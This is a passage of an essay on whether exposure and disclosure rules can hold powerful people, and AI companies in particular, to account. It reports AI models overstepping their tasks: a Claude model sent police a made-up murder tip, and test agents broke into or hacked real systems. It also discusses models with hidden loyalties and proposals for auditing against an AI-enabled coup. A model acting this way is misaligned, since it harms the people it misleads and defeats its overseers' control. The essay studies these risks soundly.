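Police body cameras are a purer test of the effect of being watched. In Washington, DC, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers and followed both groups for at least seven months (*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, 2019). Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others, so they were clearly using the cameras.

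Wearing cameras didn't measurably change the officers' behaviour. Cameras led to an estimated 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87, so the true effect could easily be zero or a reduction. Complaints from the public rose by an estimated 57 per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 41. Yokum and colleagues considered whether bystanders' phones had already had whatever effect cameras can have, but found no effect at night either, when fewer other cameras are around. About a third of calls brought officers with and without cameras to the same scene, which may have blurred the comparison a little. Earlier trials in other cities had mixed results.

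Cameras also record far more footage than people can review. At the trial's rate, 1,189 officers would upload nearly 800,000 videos a year, or roughly 145,000 hours. AI could review all of it. The trial might have a different result today if officers knew that software was checking every recording and that a supervisor would act on what it found. But the police department holds the footage, so this would happen only if the department chose to have it reviewed.

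The Panama Papers had a stronger effect on companies. This leak, published in April 2016, covered more than 214,000 shell companies set up by the law firm Mossack Fonseca. *The Value of Offshore Secrets* (O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume, 2018) identified 338 listed companies that had used these shell companies, for purposes that included financing corruption, avoiding tax and taking money from shareholders. The leak erased $174 billion of the listed companies' market value, an average of about half a billion dollars each. An earlier draft of the paper counted 397 companies and a loss of $135 billion, so the total depends on the method. The loss in that draft was only 0.7% of the companies' market value.

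The companies then sold less in countries with a reputation for corruption, and they avoided less tax. Voters played no part in this. Investors only had to agree that the companies would earn less without their secrets, not that anyone had done wrong.

This is the best evidence here that exposure can restrain a large private organisation. It also shows the limits of relying on investors, who object to misconduct that loses money. A cloud company's shares might go up if a leak proved that it was secretly depriving its competitors of compute and regulators did nothing.

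### Voice and teeth

Fox has spent much of his career studying the gap between knowing about misconduct and punishing it. In the 2007 article that made the point about shameless people, he distinguished "clear" transparency, which reveals how an institution really behaves, from "opaque" transparency, in which it publishes material that doesn't. He also distinguished "soft" accountability, where officials must explain themselves, from "hard" accountability, where they can also be punished.

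Fox's 2015 review adds the terms "voice", meaning citizens' ability to make demands, and "teeth", meaning the state's capacity to respond to them. Fox used these terms to re-examine 25 quantitative evaluations. Projects that only provided information and hoped people would act on it had mixed results. Projects that helped people organise and also strengthened the authorities they were complaining to looked much more promising.

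This fits the experiments quite well. The Metaketa flyers gave citizens a little voice but no new means of enforcement. The Brazilian audits provided both, because radio hosts and challengers took up the findings and prosecutors received the same reports. The Washington cameras recorded a great deal but gave nobody outside the department any new power over officers.

The evidence for the larger projects is weaker, however. Researchers can't randomly assign better courts to countries, and a government that helps citizens hold it to account may have been willing to improve anyway. Fox also counts partial success as success. In Mexico, for example, at most a third of the regional councils that oversaw a rural food programme acted independently, but those councils represented millions of poor people. Counting partial success seems right, though it makes the theory harder to refute.

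Kosack and Fung (2014), in *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, try to explain the mixed results by identifying three obstacles: people have to act together, those in power resist, and a decision has to pass through many hands before anything changes. They sort situations into five types according to these obstacles and report that 16 experiments largely fit their predictions. With about three experiments per type, the classification is only a rough guide, but it's useful for thinking about AI.

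A small business that learns its chatbot provider has misled it can switch providers, which involves none of the three. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a government benefit, even full knowledge of the error would help that person much less. One complaint will change little, so other claimants have to join in. The officials who bought the system will defend it. If the minister does order a correction, the order still has to pass through the department and a contractor to reach the developer.

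Many institutions have rules that let the public request documents, but officials often fail to comply when the documents would embarrass them. Honig, Lall and Parks, in *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?* (2023), studied such rules at 12 aid agencies, using data on about 20,000 projects in 183 countries, and linked enforcement of the rules to better project results. This wasn't a randomised experiment, and better-run agencies may also enforce their rules better. Still, it suggests that even getting information released partly depends on someone having the power to compel its release.

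In a broader review of 25 years of research, Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen (2017) concluded that government transparency can reduce corruption under some conditions but is less effective at building trust. Fox (2023), in *Rethinking 'What Counts' as Accountability*, described the whole field as at an "impasse".

### People whom nobody can punish

The people and companies in these studies all answered to somebody. Brazilian mayors faced voters and federal prosecutors, Indonesian village officials faced auditors and neighbours, police officers had a chief, and the companies in the Panama Papers had investors and tax authorities. Most of the people who lost their positions over the Epstein files also had boards, parties or police forces that could act against them.

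A ruler who controls the courts and doesn't need to win elections has nobody to punish them. If the chance of punishment after exposure is 1%, it stays at 1% even when exposure is certain and everyone pays attention and disapproves. The experiments can't show how such a ruler would react to exposure, because Brazil's audit lottery was possible only where the federal government had power over the mayors it audited.

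Owners of AI companies fall somewhere between a Brazilian mayor and an absolute ruler. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders couldn't remove him even if a scandal cost him many billions of dollars. But he still has to obey courts, keep advertisers and hire engineers who could work elsewhere, so for now he is closer to the mayor. That would change if AI let owners do without the workers, customers and officials who can now refuse them.

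Powerful people can also punish those who expose them. Dunning and colleagues note that dozens of anti-corruption activists in India were murdered after making lawful requests for information. In their own trials, they also saw some signs that politicians tried to stop bad news from spreading.

Exposure may even help someone who goes unpunished. While misconduct is secret, people can believe that the ruler would fall if it came out. If it comes out and nothing happens, they lose that belief. A field experiment in Mexico by Alberto Chong and colleagues, which one of the Metaketa trials built on, found something similar in ordinary elections. Telling voters about a mayor's corruption reduced support for the mayor's party, but it also reduced turnout and votes for challengers, apparently because some people decided that politics was hopeless.

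That result may not be typical, since the six Metaketa trials found no overall effect on turnout. In the Metaketa trial in Mexico, official precinct results showed that the information increased the incumbent party's share of the vote, though by less where the reported wrongdoing was worse. Perhaps many voters had assumed that their politicians were more corrupt than they were. But all these voters could cast a ballot, and visible impunity would probably discourage people more if they had no safe way to object.

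### When everyone knows that everyone knows

A good reply to this pessimism is that exposure can change what people know about one another, even if they learn nothing new about the ruler. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everyone in the crowd can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody laughs until a child says so aloud.

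The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that when acting alone is costly, people need common knowledge to act together: each must know that the others know. Take 10,000 workers, each of whom would walk out over some abuse if they expected at least 2,000 others to do the same. Even if all of them know about the abuse, they will stay at work if each believes that few others know or care. A broadcast that they all hear, and know the others are hearing, could start a strike even if it contained no new facts and no court acted on it.

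In the Philippines, President Joseph Estrada was on trial in the Senate for corruption, and television carried the hearings live. On 16 January 2001, the senators voted 11 to 10 not to open an envelope that prosecutors said held evidence against him. This open display of impunity enraged people instead of discouraging them. Crowds began gathering in Manila that night, and text messages brought many more. The heads of the armed forces withdrew their support on the 19th. Estrada left the palace the next day, after the Supreme Court cleared the way for his vice-president to take over.

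Common knowledge brought the crowd together, but the crowd succeeded because the army changed sides. A government with obedient machines in place of soldiers could have waited for everyone to go home. Common knowledge can also work in the ruler's favour. If all the workers hear the broadcast and nobody walks out the next morning, each learns that the others won't act.

The experiments offer only a little support for the theory. In three of the Metaketa trials, researchers also gave the information at public gatherings, partly so that voters would know what their neighbours had heard. Good news given this way had a large effect on votes, but bad news had none, and most of the effect came from a single trial. The stronger response in Brazilian towns with a radio station fits the theory, as does the effect of audits when officials knew their whole village would hear the results, but both findings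 also fit the simpler explanation that more people got the message.

If the theory is right, it matters how AI delivers what it finds. A person who asks an assistant about a company's misconduct gets a private answer, perhaps worded differently from everyone else's, and can't tell who else has asked. This is more like the Metaketa flyers than a radio programme or a televised vote. An AI system could uncover a scandal and explain it clearly to ten million people in separate conversations, and each of them could still think that hardly anyone else had heard about it.

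## Can the public see what the owners of AI are doing?

Outsiders mostly know what AI companies choose to publish and what is too big to hide. The companies don't yet face anything like Brazil's audit lottery, which required the mayor of any town drawn to let the auditors in.

### What satellites and permits show

Data centres are too big to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds and measures them using satellite images, permits and company statements. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has cooling equipment around it or on its roof, rows of diesel generators and a substation nearby, all visible from above. After learning that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and identified the site because its buildings looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

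The cooling equipment is especially informative because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch counts and measures the fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that how much power the computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it found seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

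Power use then gives a rough count of the chips. Servers, networking and other equipment add about 74% to the power the chips draw. A building with 100 megawatts for computing, full of chips that use one kilowatt each, would hold about 57,000 chips (100,000 kilowatts / 1.74 kilowatts per chip).

Air-quality permits help the public see what owners are building. A developer normally needs one for diesel generators because they pollute the air, and the application may include blueprints and the owner's name. Grid operators and tax agreements sometimes reveal more. Epoch had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

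The method can produce large errors. Epoch's model once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooler for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

Coverage is improving quickly, though. Epoch estimates that its database included 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media. The public relies heavily on Epoch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis has a comparable model but charges companies for access.

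Satellite images don't show what the chips are doing. Epoch often can't tell which developer is renting a site, because cloud companies keep many of these deals secret. It also can't tell whether the machines are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Outsiders can't see how a company uses its unreleased models, what it trained them to do, or who may give them orders. Images of a data center's cooling fans wouldn't reveal that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive.

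### How much the companies publish

Since 2023 a group of academics has graded AI developers on how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and compute; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies reported on themselves. The researchers gathered information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, with some help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand.

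The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the economic effects of that use.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including the two that scored lowest. But Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI, while Amazon lost 2 points and OpenAI 14, and stricter criteria can hardly explain such different drops. Some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

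A company can publish a model's parameters and still reveal little about how it made the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, scored only 30 on average.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see nothing to gain from a high one. If so, a ranking can shame the worst performers a little, but it won't motivate companies in the middle to improve.

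Some of the indicators concern power, such as those on who supplies a developer's compute, how the company divides it among its teams, and what its five largest government contracts are. But none covers who may use or instruct an unreleased model, so a company could score 100 without disclosing that.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already make some disclosure compulsory, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027:

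| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use over 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful models |
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | A summary of the training data |
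| What authorities get | Serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents, and who owns a privately held developer | Serious incidents and technical documents |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

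The American fines are tiny for the largest companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A European Commission fine of 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion, and the Commission can also restrict a model's sale. It gained these powers on 2 August, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

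California's most revealing disclosures go to officials rather than the public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. State public-records law doesn't apply to these summaries or to incident reports, though the state can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes.

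Developers may also black out parts of the documents they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as that is safe, and keep the full version for five years. This rule is sensible if someone eventually asks to see that version.

California forbids companies to make materially false statements about these risks, but it doesn't require regular outside checks. An Illinois law signed in July is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, which is a long wait given how much the models have changed in the past two years.

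The heads of the leading companies also promised the federal government in September that their companies would police themselves. They signed an agreement at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), but a moral obligation carries no penalty for breaking it.

### Accidents and misuse, but rarely power

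These laws contain little about who controls AI. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

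A model that secretly served its developer's chief executive would probably not meet this definition, because it would have the chief executive's oversight and remain under its developer's control. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it wouldn't cover a president who legally replaced officials with obedient software. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

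According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a large developer must file a statement with New York's Department of Financial Services before it builds or runs a frontier model in the state, and a privately held company must include information about its owners. The regulator could learn from this statement that a single investor had gained control of a developer, but not who can give the models orders.

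The safety frameworks that California requires companies to write could reveal a little more. A framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will evade oversight. A conscientious company might explain which executives can use its unreleased models and who checks what they do, but the law doesn't require this.

The EU's AI Act uses broader wording. The "systemic risks" that developers of the most powerful models must assess include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. That could plausibly cover a company using its assistant to manipulate voters. But the Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which is where a government's power grab would most likely begin.

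### A false tip to the police

On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. The model claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene who matched a description. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit filling in forms.

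Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October, and published a report on this and other unintended actions two days later. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. Detection took 72 days, and notifying the police took another nine. Nine days would meet California's reporting deadline but miss New York's. However, nobody was hurt, so the incident probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident in either state, and Anthropic wouldn't have had to report it.

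The police would probably never have found out by themselves. The tip had gone into their spam folder, and the model had left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). In July, Anthropic disclosed more serious incidents in which its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Two of the three also hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

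A company can find such cases because it has the records, but it may have to search many of them. Anthropic found the July cases by reviewing more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and in August found another incident, from January. Outsiders could not have done this search and cannot easily check what it missed.

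The October report also didn't name any of the government agencies involved, because some of the affected organisations had asked Anthropic to leave names out. Philadelphia's involvement is public because its police issued their own statement, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) covered on the day of the report.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing embarrassing facts that the law probably didn't require it to disclose. But a company that voluntarily reports its accidents may still keep its political plans private.

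### A leaked bill

A week later, on 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would have needed no licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, which matters because nearly all American disclosure duties are state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

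None of the disclosure laws would have revealed this. American lobbying rules require companies to report how much they spend and on which issues, but not to disclose the drafts they give legislators. The leak came early enough to matter, since Congress hadn't voted on anything, but it was possible only because the document had already left the company. Other developers may have circulated drafts that nobody leaked, so the public may know more about Anthropic's lobbying than about the lobbying of a company that does more.

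### Two resignations

Insiders can speak about things that no document records. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that public attention to the risks surged. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

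Robinson's criticism carries more weight because Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, the kind of document that the new laws rely on. But the criticism doesn't show that any report was false, and "broken" is a judgement that outsiders can't check. People who resign in protest also aren't representative of the staff, though those who stay have salaries and shares that may bias them in OpenAI's favour.

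The law gives whistleblowers limited protection. California forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The protection covers only staff whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents, and the law doesn't mention telling the press. This law probably wouldn't protect an employee who told a newspaper about a plan to bias the company's assistant.

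Each of these disclosures needed its own channel. A leaker or a departing employee couldn't have revealed the false tip in August, because apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about it. The company wouldn't have included its draft bill in its incident report, and it is hard to imagine OpenAI calling its own culture broken in a published report.

Some actions could escape all of these checks. Suppose an executive privately told an unreleased model to slant the advice it gave to government officials. No draft would circulate, perhaps no colleague would know enough to resign, and the executive's own staff would control any log of the instruction.

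### Rivals and attackers

Companies object that openness helps their competitors and attackers, which is partly true. A rival could learn from a detailed account of a model's training data, and a hacker could use a description of an unfixed flaw or of how a company protects its model's parameters.

But the commercial harm seems smaller than companies suggest. In the 2025 index, Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI disclosed, plus other information. Its revenue grew ninefold that year, so openness clearly didn't ruin it, though nobody knows how it would have done with more secrecy. The objection is also weakest for the facts that bear most on power, such as who approves the internal use of a new model, or whether the chief executive's instructions to it go into a log that the board can read. Competitors and hackers would gain little from knowing these facts.

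Where secrecy is justified, a company can disclose in confidence to an auditor or regulator, as companies already do in California with summaries of internal risks. Confidential disclosure can still hold the company to account, but the public can't tell whether it does, because an emergency-services office that read every summary carefully would look much the same from outside as one that filed them all unread.

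### Who lets the evaluators in?

Outside evaluators could check the companies' claims, but they usually need the companies' permission. In connection with the summer's cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wide access for eight weeks and let Anthropic staff share confidential information with the evaluators. But both sides must agree to any extension, so Anthropic could let the access end on schedule even if METR wanted to keep looking.

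*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes between deciding what to test and controlling the compute, funding and model access that a test needs. Documents from twelve African evaluation projects showed that evaluators who only decided what to test never achieved more than partial independence. The same division appeared in three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes, most of them in rich countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but no document shows it running a model.

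The sample is small, and the finding is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count evaluators as independent only if they can continue without anyone else's approval. But an evaluator who expects to need access to the next model still has a reason to judge this one leniently, even if the company never makes a threat. Public funding would help evaluators pay for compute, but it wouldn't give them access to a closed model.

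A legal right of access would let outsiders see what the owners of AI are doing. Since August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent. It may soon test how far its powers go. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps this month, over AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

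Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission may have to wait until a developer puts a model on the market, and a company that kept its best model for itself might never have to let outsiders examine it.

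## What would keep control of AI spread out?

Outsiders would depend less on an AI company's permission if they had capable models of their own and enough compute to run them. But even then, one president could control the AI that runs the army, so several people have to share command of the most important systems. And if AI makes wages lose their value, people will need some other claim on the income AI produces.

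### Open-weight models

The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it published the model's parameters about two weeks later. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 points on an index that combines ten tests. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher at launch, with 58, while the leading models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that six weeks after launch Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points.

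The gap between open and closed models changes with every release, so an average is more informative than any single score. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Models can learn public questions during training, so the longer lag is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work. On either estimate, a closed developer's lead over open models lasts less than a year. If AI progress speeds up, though, a few months' lead will matter more.

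Kimi K3.1 Pro is much easier to download than to run, as 问舟 (2026) points out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article for the Chinese technology site ITHome. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even compressed. A top consumer graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 44 of them just to hold the model. Sixteen of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips would be more realistic. They would cost nearly $900,000 a year at about $50 an hour for eight, the price given in Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*. A city government or a group of newspapers could afford that, but a household could not.

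Smaller models need far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Still, in a survey of 1,411 developers in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure or compute, which 27% named as a challenge, while 17% said the models weren't good enough.

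Open weights also depend heavily on China. Seven of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its traffic probably overstates the Chinese share, since heavy users of a closed model tend to buy directly from its developer. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, cites a ministry's count of over 10 billion downloads worldwide. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because one company's servers can download the same model many times.

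So the main alternative to a few American companies depends on what one authoritarian government allows. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness with control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. If China stopped its companies from publishing new models, nobody could withdraw the old ones, but they would fall further behind. After a year, a four-month lag would grow to sixteen months unless developers elsewhere took over.

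American companies might also get better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). An unnamed US official told Reuters in November that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, though two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Open weights also don't show what a model was trained on. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Someone who runs such a model can test and modify it, but may not be able to tell whether the developer gave it a hidden loyalty.

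### Access for courts, legislators and the press

A legislature will struggle to check a government that has newer AI models. Forethought therefore recommends sharing AI's general reasoning and planning abilities with the public or, if that is too dangerous, with many people inside the developer, its auditors, the executive and the legislature. It also recommends telling legislators from every major party what the models can do and who is using them.

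A law could require any developer that sells a model to the government to offer courts, opposition parties and newspapers the same version at the same time and price. Congress set a precedent in budgeting when it created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 so that it would no longer have to rely on the president's staff for its figures. Guaranteed access to AI models is still only a proposal.

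Such a law would fail if the government or the developer could read what users asked. The US Justice Department logged lawmakers' searches of the Epstein files, and an opposition party's questions to an AI model would reveal much more about its plans. The party would need to run the model on machines that neither the government nor the developer could inspect. Access for the press is harder because somebody has to decide who counts as a journalist. If the model is safe enough to open to the public, doing so avoids that decision.

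### Public and shared compute

Governments already give researchers time on public machines, through the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC programme. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats shared compute as a commons, like a fishery or an irrigation system. As with water, an hour of compute that one person uses is gone for everyone else. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that such commons could last for centuries if their users helped set the rules, monitored one another, and punished cheats lightly at first and then more heavily. By this standard, a public supercomputer isn't a commons if its users have no say in the rules.

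Public machines are also small. JUPITER, a EuroHPC supercomputer that opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Google had about 200 times as much compute at the end of that year. JUPITER couldn't train a competitor to the best closed models, but it could run several hundred copies of Kimi at once. That might be enough for the courts, universities and newsrooms of a medium-sized country.

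Garrido-Merchán lists the compute bottleneck among the main obstacles, along with free-riding (using a shared resource without contributing) and "openwashing" (a company calling something open while keeping control of it). A government that owns the computers can also favour its friends. An independent board that allocated computing time and published its decisions would give users more protection.

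### Training over the internet

Some companies want to avoid both governments and hyperscalers by training models on scattered machines. This is difficult because the chips in a training cluster constantly exchange data, and home internet connections are far too slow for that.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to spread out control, which is for separate participants to train a model together. Each participant trained a separate copy of the model for 30 steps and then sent the others a summary of the changes, compressed more than 146-fold. A validator program scored the contributions by testing whether they improved the model, and the participants averaged the best ones into their copies. In principle anyone could join, but each participant needed eight B200 chips. About 20 took part, and the model performed about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released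 in 2023.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so it took about 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The table compares this with other runs, using the same formula for the scattered ones and Epoch AI's estimates for the rest:

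| Model | Training hardware | Operations | Relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | Scattered | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 1/700 |
| Pluralis-8B | Scattered | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/18 |
| Covenant-72B | Scattered | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Data centre | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 12 |
| GPT-5 | Data centre | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 140 |
| Grok 4 | Data centre | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 |

The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and both models date from 2025, so the gap to today's best models may be larger.

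Most claims about decentralised AI training come from companies that sell it or from their supporters. *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, published on the promotional site TAO Daily, calls Orion-100B the largest decentralised run ever announced. It had the most parameters, but training stopped after about 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of the number used to train Covenant-72B.

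Pluralis-8B is more impressive, although the evidence for it also comes from the company behind it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained the model in 40 days at 63% of a data centre's efficiency. Each machine held only part of the model, so people with modest hardware could take part.

Spreading training across many machines does not necessarily spread out control. A single program admitted every machine to the Pluralis run, and Pluralis hosted the services that saved the model's progress. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left the Bittensor network in April and alleged that one of the network's founders still had authority over it, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). This is one side of a business dispute, but Covenant AI had more reason than most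 to believe in the network.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough hardware this decade. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands. But he can imagine decentralized training producing many of the models that run on personal devices.

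However, a model can be useful without frontier compute. Kimi K2.5, released about six months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index with roughly a ninetieth of the training compute. Its developer, Moonshot, may have benefited from other companies' discoveries, and perhaps from their models' outputs. Volunteers could benefit in the same way, but relying on others' work would always keep them somewhat behind.

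### Sharing command

A government could run open models on public machines and still put one person in charge of them all. Forethought therefore proposes rules about who may order AI systems to do what. The systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass a developer's security or insert a hidden loyalty. No individual should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would either pass through several officials or need several approvals, and a judge might be able to veto them.

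Auditors would then have to check that the systems follow these rules. Forethought wants them to see a model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the training code with a record of every change to it. Developers would take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and save it in several safe places. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so an inspector could tell whether the army was running the model that the auditors had approved. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when it was taken.

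Forethought also recommends that armed forces develop their AI with models from several independent companies. Suppose each company has a 10% chance of supplying AI with a hidden loyalty. If one company supplies the whole army, the whole army has a 10% chance of being disloyal. If three companies supply a third each, the chance that at least two thirds of the army is disloyal is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. But the chance that at least one third is disloyal rises to 1 − 0.9³ = 27%.

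Splitting a contract for military AI among three suppliers is safer only if the loyal two-thirds of the army's systems would stop the other third. Even a small coup can succeed if the rest of the army stays out, so the loyal systems would need standing orders to resist. The suppliers also have to be independent. If all three wrote their software with the same AI model, a hidden loyalty in that model could spread to the whole army.

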